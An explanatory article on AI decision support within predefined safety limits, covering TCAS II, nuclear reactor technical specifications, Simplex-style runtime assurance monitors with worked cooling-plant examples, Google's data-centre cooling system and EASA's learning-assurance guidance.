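# AI decision support within predefined safety limits

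## Advisers, operators and safety limits

In AI decision support, an AI system (the adviser) recommends actions to a person (the operator), who decides what to do and acts. The adviser does not carry out the actions itself. The operator might be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician, or someone on the staff of a chemical plant or a grid control room. Operators already work within safety limits that other people set in advance. For example, a reactor has a maximum coolant pressure, an airliner has a minimum flying speed, and a patient under anaesthesia has a minimum blood oxygen level. A safety limit is usually a bound on something an instrument can measure. Together, the limits enclose the safe envelope, the set of states in which engineers or doctors judge the plant, aircraft or patient to be safe.

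An adviser is useful in this setting only if its recommendations and their consequences stay within the safety limits. Engineers worked on this problem long before modern AI, using much simpler software. Airliners have carried such an adviser for decades, and nuclear plants have the most carefully written limits of any industry.

### One recommendation, from measurement to action

The airliner system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Congress required it after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and it entered full-time service in the United States in June 1990, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011). It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS II uses fixed rules and thresholds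 rather than a trained model, but it still acts as an adviser, recommending a manoeuvre that the pilot then flies.

The loop begins with measurement. The unit interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and works out from the replies how far away each one is, how high, and roughly in what direction. Successive replies give the closing speed, and from that the unit estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, a quantity engineers write as the Greek letter tau:

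tau (seconds) = 3,600 × range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

If two aircraft at about 8,000 feet are closing at 480 knots, the first alert comes 40 seconds before they would meet, when they are 5.3 nautical miles apart, and the second at 25 seconds, when they are 3.3 miles apart. The unit makes a similar estimate for altitude, and it issues an alert only if the aircraft are converging or already close in both range and altitude. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the ratio of distance to closing speed can stay large even as they get close, so at short range the unit uses a fixed distance threshold instead of a time threshold.

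The first alert is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, and the crew look for the other aircraft. Under the FAA's current guidance for airlines, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), crews learn not to leave their assigned path because of this alert alone. The second alert, 15 to 35 seconds ahead, is a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

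To propose an advisory, the TCAS II software picks a direction first and then a strength. It selects the option that changes the current flight path least while still giving the required vertical gap. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two units exchange messages, and the unit that detects the threat later rules out any advisory that would send both aircraft the same way.

In TCAS II, the adviser's own software then checks the advice against a list of prohibitions, such as no order to descend close to the ground, before anything reaches the crew. A designer can instead build a safety monitor, a simple separate component that tests each recommendation against the safety limits. If the monitor rejects a recommendation, the system needs a backup action, meaning a trusted action or controller that can return it to safety. The backup action must begin while the system is still in a recoverable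 state, one from which that action can keep it inside the envelope.

Then the system shows its advice. The crew hear "Climb, climb" and see a vertical-speed dial with a green arc to fly and red arcs to avoid. They decide whether to follow the advice, but the FAA says they should comply at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the flight or they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. The last step is the pilot's action, which the design assumes will begin within five seconds. The loop then repeats with new measurements. If the pilot reacts late, or the other aircraft manoeuvres so that the original advice no longer works, "Climb" may change to "Increase climb" or reverse to "Descend, descend NOW".

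### What a limit can bound

TCAS II has more than one kind of prohibition, and people can mean different things when they say that an adviser "stays within its limits".

Some limits restrict when the adviser may give advice. TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground, and none against an aircraft that does not report its altitude. If a stall, terrain or windshear warning sounds, it issues only traffic advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends. An AI component's operational design domain is the declared set of conditions under which it is meant to work and has been assured.

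Other limits restrict what the adviser may recommend. TCAS II never recommends a turn. It cannot recommend a descent below 1,100 feet, or a steeper descent below 1,450 feet, and with some flap and landing settings it cannot recommend a climb.

Finally, there are limits on the states the physical system may enter. They keep an aircraft from getting too near the ground, flying too slowly to stay in the air, or coming too close to another aircraft. The other limits are means of keeping the system within these. A permitted action can still lead to an unsafe state. For example, "Descend" may be a permitted recommendation at 1,200 feet, but a pilot who overdoes the descent can still endanger the aircraft. A limit on states can be used to screen a recommendation only if a person or a machine can predict the state to which the recommended action will lead.

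### A reactor's nested limits

Limits on states are at their most developed in nuclear power. Every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, a binding set of operating requirements, under a federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.36. The rule's text, which appears in the online federal code as eCFR's *Technical specifications*, separates three things that everyday speech would call limits:

- A safety limit bounds an important process variable, such as coolant pressure, to protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in.
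- A limiting safety system setting is the value at which an automatic protective device acts. The plant must choose it so that the device corrects the trouble before the variable passes the safety limit.
- A limiting condition for operation states the least that the equipment must be able to do for the plant to run safely.

The numerical limits come from the plant's safety analysis, which studies the accidents the plant has to withstand. In an example from Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training material, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), so the specification sets its limit at the same value. An error in the analysis can therefore make the limit wrong too.

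South Texas Project's *Reactor Coolant System and Connected Systems*, a chapter of the safety report for a two-unit plant in Texas, gives real values for coolant pressure:

| Pressure (psig) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,260 | Water sprays begin to bring the pressure down |
| 2,310 | Alarm; sprays fully open |
| 2,335 | Relief valves open |
| 2,380 | Automatic shutdown of the reactor (the "trip") |
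| 2,485 | Safety valves begin to open; design pressure of the system |
| 3,107 | Pressure used to test the system |

The safety limit is higher than the setpoints of all the protective devices. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a template for Westinghouse reactors such as these, gives it as 2,735 psig, about 10 percent above the South Texas design pressure. The NRC prints that figure in brackets because each plant supplies its own.

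The values are spaced apart because instruments are never exact and a shutdown takes time. The template defines a response time for the trip, which runs from the moment the measured value passes its setting until the coils that hold the control rods lose their voltage. Pressure can keep rising during that time. Nesting also keeps the drastic measures in reserve. According to another piece of NRC training material, the relief valves exist to stop the pressure from reaching the automatic trip or the safety valves, so a moderate disturbance need not shut down the plant.

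Conditions for operation concern readiness, so a plant can violate one while nothing is happening. The safety valves at South Texas had to open at 2,485 psig, plus or minus 2 percent. In October 2001, with Unit 1 shut down for refuelling, staff tested the three valves they had removed from it, and all three opened at too low a pressure. South Texas Project's *Licensee Event Report* records this as a violation. A valve that opens early still limits the pressure, but it narrows the gap between the pressure that triggers the automatic trip and the pressure at which the valve opens.

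Breaching a safety limit also has different consequences from breaching a condition for operation. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and it may not restart until the Commission authorises it. If the pressure limit is exceeded while the reactor is running, the template gives operators one hour to bring the pressure back within the limit and take the reactor out of power operation. If the reactor is already shut down, they have five minutes to restore the pressure. After a breach of a condition for operation, operators may instead follow a permitted remedy in the specifications, often with a deadline of hours or days. Where the specifications offer alternatives, operators have an action set, which is a short list of permitted actions from which they must choose.

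An adviser in such a control room would do nearly all its work between normal pressure and the alarm. The automatic trip would stay where it is and act on the measured pressure, whatever the adviser had recommended. This protection differs from a safety monitor, which checks the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

### How much to automate

TCAS II leaves the flying to the pilot, while the reactor trip acts without human approval. Engineers describe such differences with levels of automation, a ten-step scale that dates back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level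 7 up it acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the person afterwards. An adviser in the strict sense belongs at levels 2 to 4.

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, that designers set the level separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. TCAS II, for example, is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information. It then suggests a single option, which the pilot carries out, except on aircraft whose autopilot can fly the advisory itself. A hospital system that reads scans and one that recommends doses may both be called "decision support" even though they automate different functions.

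Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot with a collision adviser, for example, must also judge its advice. One known error in doing so is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, even when other evidence shows that the system is wrong.

### Inside every limit and still wrong

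That tendency matters more because limits do not catch all bad advice. Suppose an aircraft is 300 feet above an airliner, but a faulty altimeter makes its transponder report an altitude 300 feet below the airliner's. The airliner's TCAS II has no better source for the other aircraft's altitude, so it issues a "Climb" instruction. At 8,000 feet, this instruction breaks none of the system's prohibitions, even though it steers the airliner towards the other aircraft.

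The FAA says that on rare occasions a collision-avoidance unit picks up replies from its own aircraft's transponder and treats them as a threat at exactly the same position and height. The crew may follow the resulting advisory without knowing that nothing is there, and may end up far from the path controllers assigned. The FAA acknowledges that crews may not have time during an encounter to find out whether an advisory is false, and asks them to report suspicious ones afterwards.

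How much an adviser's errors count against it depends on the alternative. Safety studies that the FAA cites predicted that TCAS II would cause some near mid-air collisions but cut the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. These modelled figures assume that pilots respond in the way the software was designed for. The case for TCAS II never depended on every advisory being right. In other fields too, advice can stay within safety limits and still be wrong. Halving the output of a healthy reactor keeps every pressure in bounds but is a bad recommendation, and a dose can be in the approved range but go to a patient who needs a different drug.

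Limits tight enough to stop everything bad also cause nuisance alerts, which are unnecessary warnings or refusals. Collision-avoidance systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that in busy airspace near airports they would raise so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. TCAS II still produces some nuisance alerts, typically when an aircraft climbs or descends fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet above or below another and then levels off as its pilot intended. Its successor, ACAS Xa, uses an estimated risk of collision instead of fixed times and distances, and issues fewer resolution advisories for equivalent protection.

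### Where the safety should come from

Engineers, regulators and psychologists propose four main ways to use AI advice safely. The first is an independent safety monitor that tests every recommendation, so that nobody has to trust the adviser. The second is to certify the adviser itself, on the ground that a monitor can block dangerous advice but cannot make advice good. The developer must then show that the adviser performs well throughout its operational design domain. The third is to rely on a qualified operator who knows the situation, can refuse the advice and is responsible for the result. The fourth is to have the adviser display the limits and the options within them, instead of a single recommendation, and let the operator choose.

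## The case for an independent check on every recommendation

Checking an action is often easier than finding a good one. An AI adviser may combine thousands of measurements to recommend a pump setting, and no engineer can test the adviser in every situation where it will be used. But an engineer needs only a temperature reading, a simple model of the plant and the safety limit to check whether that setting would overheat the plant. People who favour an independent check therefore accept that the adviser is too complex to verify, and put their effort into a small safety monitor that screens its recommendations.

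The design dates from the 1990s. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described how to introduce new control software into a running system, and demonstrated it on a thin-film deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. In their Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller protects the plant from a more capable but untrusted one. Lui Sha, one of the group, later described this as using "simplicity to control complexity".

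Runtime assurance designs check a system while it runs, instead of proving everything about it beforehand. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give two reasons for the approach's appeal: the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Both reasons apply to AI advisers, which developers may retrain or replace many times during the life of a plant.

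Aviation has a standard for this approach, published by the international standards body ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. Under the standard, a manufacturer can use a component whose source code it cannot obtain, or upgrade the complex function later with fewer changes to the approval. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

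### Monitor, switch and backup

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the architecture in the standard, which they helped to revise. Applied to an adviser, it works in five steps:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data for validity and consistency, and passes on only the data that survive.
2. The adviser computes a recommendation. It may use unchecked data as well.
3. The safety monitor tests the recommendation against the safety limits, using only the checked data.
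4. A switch passes the recommendation on if the monitor accepts it, and otherwise selects the backup action. It must always select exactly one of the two.
5. The operator sees whichever action the switch selected.

The developer must prove the safety of the monitor, switch and backup instead of the adviser. The developer first works out how much assurance the adviser's job would normally require, and must then assure all three components to that level. If a mistake in the job could destroy an aircraft, the monitor must meet aviation's most demanding assurance level. The backup may perform worse than the adviser, but it must work safely everywhere the adviser operates.

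Nagarajan and colleagues apply that last demand to every operating point, requiring a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developer must build one or forbid operation there. For example, an adviser might be able to handle a plant's start-up, but the operational design domain must exclude start-up if no trusted backup exists for it.

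Brat and Pai (2023) write in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, that the monitor must be simpler than the function it watches. They also ask that it be as independent as possible, so that whatever makes that function fail does not disable the monitor too. A second AI model trained on the same data would therefore be a poor monitor, and a checker built from a language model would have to overcome the same objection.

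The switch needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched switch, which returns to the main controller as soon as the danger signal clears, from a latched one, which returns only when a separate release condition is met. An unlatched switch can chatter, flipping between the two sources near the boundary. Chattering wears out parts in a machine, and on an operator's screen it would appear as advice that reverses every few seconds.

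### Why the next state must be recoverable

The simplest monitor, which only checks whether the predicted next state is within the safety limit, can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it breaks no limit, but no driver can stop it in time. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the system can still stay within the limits.

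A small cooling plant shows the same thing in numbers. Its temperature T must not exceed 90 °C. At each step the plant gains 4 degrees, and each unit of coolant flow u removes 2:

T' = T + 4 − 2u

Here T' is the temperature one step later. The valve is slow, so the flow can change by only one unit per step. The plant is at 85 °C with the flow at 1, and the adviser, perhaps to save pumping energy, recommends cutting the flow to 0.

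The next temperature would be 85 + 4 = 89 °C, which is inside the limit. But the operator could then raise the flow only back to 1, and the temperature would reach 89 + 4 − 2 = 91 °C, above the limit. Cutting the flow therefore makes a breach unavoidable. Holding the flow at 1 gives 87 °C instead. The operator can then raise the flow to 2, which keeps the temperature at 87 °C, and then to 3, which lowers it.

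| Flow chosen now | Next temperature (°C) | Temperature after the best recovery step (°C) | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 91 | No |
| 1 | 87 | 87 | Yes |
| 2 | 85 | 83 | Yes |

A monitor can test for recoverability by simulating the recommended action for one step, then the backup action (raising the flow by one unit each step), and rejecting the recommendation if the temperature ever passes 90 °C. In this plant the simulation can stop once the flow reaches 2, because the temperature then no longer rises. Alternatively, the designer can work out all the recoverable states in advance, so that the monitor only has to look up the answer. If the valve moves in whole units, the plant is recoverable up to 88 °C when the flow is 0, and up to 90 °C when the flow is 1 or more.

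Hobbs and colleagues explain that working out the set in advance leaves little to compute during operation, but becomes intractable for systems with many interacting variables. They say simulation handles such systems better, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Engineers often describe the safe set by a function h of the state x. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so "safe" means h(x) ≥ 0. In the cooling plant the obvious choice is h = 90 − T, the number of degrees to spare. The monitor then accepts an action only if the next state x' satisfies the barrier condition:

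h(x') ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

γ (gamma) is the largest share of the remaining margin that one action may use. If the margin is nonnegative now, so is the right-hand side, and the next state is therefore also in the safe set. As long as the system can find an action that meets the condition at every step, it never leaves the set. A small γ forces it to slow down early as it nears the edge, while γ = 1 requires only that the next state be in the set. Hobbs and colleagues give the continuous-time version, which limits how fast h may fall at any moment. The stepwise version suits an adviser that updates its recommendation at intervals.

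With γ = 0.5, an action may use up at most half of the margin. At 85 °C the margin is 5 degrees, so the next margin must be at least 2.5 degrees. The monitor therefore rejects cutting the flow to 0, which would leave a margin of 1 degree, and accepts holding the flow at 1, which would leave 3 degrees.

The same condition can also repair a recommendation. Instead of switching to the backup, a safety filter picks the permitted action nearest to the one the adviser recommended:

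minimise (u − u_adv)², subject to h(x') ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

where u_adv is the recommended flow. In the cooling plant the next margin is 1 + 2u, so the condition requires a flow of at least 0.75. The filter would change the recommendation from 0 to 0.75, or to 1 if the valve moves only in whole units. Hobbs and colleagues find that such filters intervene more smoothly than a switch does, at the cost of heavier computation.

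The formula guarantees safety only if the designer chooses h and γ well. With γ = 0.8, the next margin need only be 1 degree. Cutting the flow to 0 leaves 1 degree, so the monitor would accept the advice that leads to 91 °C. This happens because h = 90 − T does not account for the slow valve. A better choice is the smaller of 90 − T and 88 − T + 2u, where u is the current flow. This function turns negative exactly when raising the flow can no longer keep the temperature from exceeding 90 °C. At 89 °C with no flow, its value is −1, so the monitor rejects the cut for every permitted γ. For real systems, the hardest part of the method is finding such a function that does not also exclude many safe states.

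### Screening advice instead of commands

With an adviser, the designer also has to decide what the operator sees when a recommendation fails the test.

Suppressing the recommendation keeps dangerous advice off the screen, but giving no advice can also be unsafe. If the cooling plant is at 85 °C and an operator who receives no advice leaves the flow at 1, the temperature will rise to 87, 89 and then 91 °C. The system needs to show a backup recommendation, in this case to raise the flow, or at least a notice that it has withheld a recommendation.

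If the system amends the recommendation, as the safety filter does, the operator gets something close to what the adviser proposed, but any explanation that came with the original may no longer fit. For example, a reason for stopping the pump does not explain why it should run at three-quarters of a unit. The system can also show the original with a warning flag. This gives the operator the most information but removes the guarantee, since the operator can still follow the flagged advice.

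A fourth possibility is to check the operator's choice. ASTM allows a person to fill the role of the complex function, so the same monitor can test a human action before the plant carries it out. This catches manual slips and cases where an operator rejects sound advice and does something worse. Whether the system should then block the action or only warn the operator is a separate dispute.

Checking at the moment of action also catches advice that has become unsafe because of a delay. Suppose the plant is at 82 °C with the flow at 1, and the adviser recommends cutting the flow to 0. The temperature would rise to 86 °C, and the operator could then hold it at 88 °C, so the monitor is right to accept the recommendation. But if the operator is busy and acts two steps later, the plant has already reached 86 °C. The same cut then takes it to 90 °C and, even with the best recovery, to 92 °C. A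 monitor that tests only the recommendation must therefore allow for the slowest likely response or put an expiry time on the advice.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) adds another kind of edit. Its monitor can suppress or delay a command, but it can also insert one that the main controller never gave. In a simulated test, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind, and its faulty controller repeatedly issues commands to accelerate. Without a monitor, the car gets too close. The monitor delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 metres. When the gap later falls below 100 metres, the monitor inserts a command to hold speed. It suppresses another acceleration at 79 metres and, about 1.7 seconds later, inserts a command to slow down.

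For an adviser, insertion would mean that the monitor can issue a message when the adviser gives no recommendation. A monitor that only screens recommendations does nothing when one is missing.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used an AI system as both an adviser and a controller for cooling its data centres, with checks on its output in both roles. In July 2016, Google reported on the advisory stage, for which its engineers had trained neural networks on historical readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power and pump speeds. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could test each recommended action against the operating constraints.

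Google tested the system in a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. With them on, cooling took 40 percent less energy. PUE overhead, which also includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies outside cooling, fell by 15 percent, and the site reached its lowest PUE ever.

The operators learned from the adviser, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they also told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

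By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and selects the actions that use the least energy within the safety constraints. A person carrying out these decisions would have to do so 288 times a day.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, and most of them match parts of the Simplex design:

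- The system estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Two layers of verification check every action. The AI in the cloud tests it against a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the control system on site then tests it against its own constraints.
- Continuous monitoring watches for violations of the safety constraints.
- If the AI does violate a constraint, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state.
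- The transfer is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- The on-site rules that ran the cooling before remain as the backup.
- The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The on-site check is the closest to an independent monitor, because it runs on separate equipment with its own constraints. The cloud check is less independent because it relies on neural networks to predict whether an action will keep the temperature within bounds, and nobody has verified those networks in the way Simplex requires. The system switches automatically to a neutral state after a violation, which protects the servers only if the operators set the constraints well short of damaging temperatures.

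When direct control began, the system used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 percent, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The earlier 40 percent figure compares recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30 percent figure is an average over time against past performance, so the difference does not show that direct control worked worse. Gamble and Gao had also confined the new system to a narrower operating range. They acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

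Gamble and Gao do not say how often either layer rejected an action, so their figures do not show how much trouble the checks prevented. The figures are still good evidence that an AI system can do valuable work inside tight constraints. The operators' request also shows that when a system's advice is usually good and its checks work, the people who carry out its recommendations can come to see that work as a chore.

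### What a proof of the design covers

Because the monitor and backup are simple, engineers can hope to prove that the design works. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, did so for Simplex with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems, or drones.) They proved that the whole system stays safe if the designer can establish three conditions:

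- At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's test is satisfied or the backup could safely take over.
- While the untrusted controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and whenever the monitor's test fails, the backup can still safely take over.
- Once the backup takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The general proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box, so it holds for any controller, including a neural network. But to apply the proof, the designer needs to know something about what the controller can do in the physical world. In their three drone examples, Slagel and colleagues assume limits on how fast the aircraft can fly.

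The work also revealed requirements that a designer might have missed. A real monitor samples its sensors at intervals, and the system can cross a boundary just after a sample. In one example, a drone must stay behind another, and Slagel and colleagues could complete the proof only by requiring the sampling interval to be no longer than the time the drone needs to brake from its highest to its lowest speed.

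In another, a fixed-wing drone flies freely inside a circle and must turn back when it enters a surrounding ring. The ring has to be as wide as the distance the drone can cover between two samples, plus twice its turning radius. A drone that flies at up to 50 metres per second, with a sample every half second and a turning radius of 100 metres, would need a ring 225 metres wide.

### Faulty sensors, wrong models and conflicting monitors

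A proof applies to a model of the system, and critics of runtime assurance point out that a real plant can differ from the model. The simplest difference is a bad measurement. If the thermometer in the cooling plant reads 85 °C when the true temperature is 89 °C, the monitor will approve holding the flow at 1, and the plant will reach 91 °C. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, but a reading of 85 °C would pass both. To catch the error, the input manager needs a second source, such as another thermometer, because an adviser and a monitor that share one faulty sensor will both be wrong in the same way.

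The monitor's model of the plant can be wrong too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design deals with software faults, while a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so the backup no longer works as designed. Suppose deposits in the pipes halve the cooling, so each unit of flow removes 1 degree instead of 2. At 85 °C the monitor still approves holding the flow at 1. The temperature rises to 88 instead of 87, and even if the operator then raises the flow at every step, the temperature reaches 90 and then 91.

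The usual remedy is to assume a range of errors and require safety in the worst case. If the designer of the cooling plant allows for an extra degree of heating at every step, the highest recoverable temperature falls from 90 to 89 °C when the flow is 1, and from 88 to 86 °C when it is 0. This stricter monitor can guarantee safety only while errors stay within the assumed range. One extra degree would not cover the blocked pipes, where the error grows with the flow. To address this problem, Wang and colleagues proposed a modified architecture meant to handle software and physical failures together.

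A plant with several limits may have several monitors, and their instructions can conflict. In the cooling plant, one monitor might call for more flow to lower the temperature while another calls for less to protect a pipe from high pressure. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. An integrated monitor checks all the limits together and can find an action that satisfies them all, but it costs much more to build. Separate monitors are easier to verify one by one, and a priority rule then deals with the most urgent danger first. A drone built this way might leave its permitted airspace when it climbs to avoid the ground.

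The ASTM standard requires a clear order of priority but leaves the method to the designer, and Nagarajan and colleagues list choosing between competing monitors as a problem that needs more research. Unlike an automatic controller, an adviser can alert the operator when no action satisfies every limit, provided there is time for a person to respond.

### Safe advice that does not help

Each of these precautions makes the monitor stricter and so adds nuisance alerts. To measure this drawback, Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers track how often the monitor steps in, how much it changes the action, and how large a safe set it leaves for the main controller. The Google system's developers deliberately accepted this drawback when they narrowed its operating range.

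A monitor can also let through advice that breaks no safety limit but defeats the purpose of the work. Tsai and Hariri tested this in a driving simulator (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They gave a car a route with required checkpoints, forbidden zones and limited fuel, then introduced faults into its high-level commands. A faulty command might make the car skip a checkpoint or waste fuel without causing a collision.

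Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44 percent of the time with no monitor. Adding a Simplex monitor for driving safety did not change that rate, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. Tsai and Hariri then built a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command likely to break a safety limit or make the mission impossible. With it, the car succeeded 73 percent of the time. The new monitor also worked with commands from a neural network that others had trained for highway driving. In a trial of 36 runs, it raised the network's success rate from 28 percent to 75 percent.

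The number of steps the monitor looked ahead made a large difference. With one step, it intervened about 17 times per run, but the car still succeeded only 52 percent of the time because many rejections came too late to save the mission. With four steps, it intervened about 5 times and the car succeeded 72 percent of the time. Looking further ahead added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 8 percent of good commands with four steps, 11 percent with six and 2 percent with eight. These rates vary too erratically to show much about how looking further ahead affects mistaken rejections.

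In every run that still failed, the monitor had already activated the backup, which could only slow the car and keep it in its lane. That was often not enough in heavy traffic. A monitor can improve the result only as far as its backup can, and the same would be true of an adviser whose only fallback is a cautious standard recommendation.

This extra ability made the monitor less independent. To check whether a command serves the mission, the monitor has to contain the checkpoints, the forbidden zones and a forecast of progress. As more criteria for good advice are built into a monitor, it becomes more like a second adviser and harder to verify. A monitor that checked whether a patient needs a drug at all would have to do much of the diagnosis itself.

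Supporters of runtime assurance disagree about how much assurance the AI adviser itself needs when a monitor is present. The ASTM standard allows a complex function that has never been through the usual assurance process. Brat and Pai reject this, arguing that the developer has to show that the whole system is safe, and that assuring the AI component adds a defence against unforeseen interactions. They also note that, under the standard itself, designers are not supposed to use a monitor to make up for a poor complex function, and they argue that nobody can tell whether the function is poor without some process for assuring it.

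Hobbs and colleagues likewise want some confidence in the main controller, and they advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job or ordinary testing is enough. A monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. A plant whose operators could work from a short table of rules needs neither an AI adviser nor a monitor. Where an adviser is worth having, its quality still matters, because each time the monitor rejects its advice the operator gets the backup's recommendation, and designers choose backups for safety rather than performance.

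## The case for certifying the adviser itself

A safety monitor can miss bad advice that breaks no limit, as the Simplex monitor did in Tsai and Hariri's driving tests. An adviser that always picks the weaker of two permitted doses could pass every check while patients recovered more slowly than they should. A monitor may even make matters worse if operators take its approval to mean that the advice is good, not just within limits.

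Some engineers and regulators conclude that the developer must show the adviser itself works throughout its operational design domain. Brat and Pai want some of this evidence even when a monitor is present. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned the idea into detailed guidance.

### EASA's levels and learning assurance

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA sorts AI systems by who decides and who acts. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1B covers systems that help the person choose what to do, so an adviser belongs there. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person watches remotely or not at all. If TCAS II used rules learned from data, it would be at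 Level 1B on most aircraft, and at Level 2 on those whose autopilot can fly the advisory.

Engineers usually assure aviation software by breaking down each requirement until every piece of code traces back to one, then testing the pieces. This does not work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no part of the network corresponds to a particular requirement. EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well on data that was not used in training.

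EASA draws the process as a W, adapted from the V-shaped diagram engineers use for ordinary software. The developer first writes requirements for the AI component and its data, then collects the data and divides them into separate sets for training the model, tuning it during training, and testing it afterwards. The tests include noisy inputs, bad weather, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and inputs chosen to make the model fail.

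The developer must then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. Conversion can change the model's behaviour, so the developer tests the converted model as well. For example, the new hardware may round numbers differently. Finally, the developer checks that the data and tests covered all the declared conditions.

That last check is difficult because the number of combinations grows fast. One method in the guidance divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counts the data points in each cell. Ten parameters with ten intervals each produce ten billion cells, more than any developer can fill. EASA asks for a performance evaluation that covers every pair of parameters. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, or 4,500 cells, which is feasible, but such a test could miss a failure that occurs only when three unusual conditions coincide.

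EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. For models trained on labelled examples, it will at first refuse AI components at the two highest assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft or cause serious or fatal injuries. This restriction would very probably apply to a collision adviser built from neural networks.

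EASA also does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of items within an AI component, which removes much of the incentive to add a monitor. Under the ASTM standard, by contrast, a monitor and backup can replace assurance of the complex function. EASA still expects developers to protect against the risks that remain when nobody can fully explain a model, but as a supplement to learning assurance.

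EASA's position on some tools used on the ground is closer to that of the monitor's supporters. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The developer of a planning tool could therefore avoid much of the qualification work if engineers checked every plan, but a pilot with 20 seconds to respond to an advisory cannot verify it that thoroughly.

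Certification also slows improvement. The guidance in Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval. A developer who wants to replace or reuse a model must assess the effects of the change, whereas in a Simplex design the safety proof for the monitor and backup can remain valid when the adviser is replaced.

### Declaring a domain, and noticing when the system leaves it

Evidence for an adviser is only as good as the description of the conditions the evidence covers. EASA uses two such descriptions. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, such as altitudes, weather and types of airspace, and the operational design domain describes the conditions for the AI component in more detail. For example, a camera-based landing aid might need bounds on image brightness and on blur from vibration.

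The ranges can depend on one another. For example, a high speed can be inside the domain at high altitude but outside it near the ground. The component's domain may also be narrower than the system's. If a model performs poorly in fog, the developer can exclude fog from the model's domain, but the system then needs another way to handle it.

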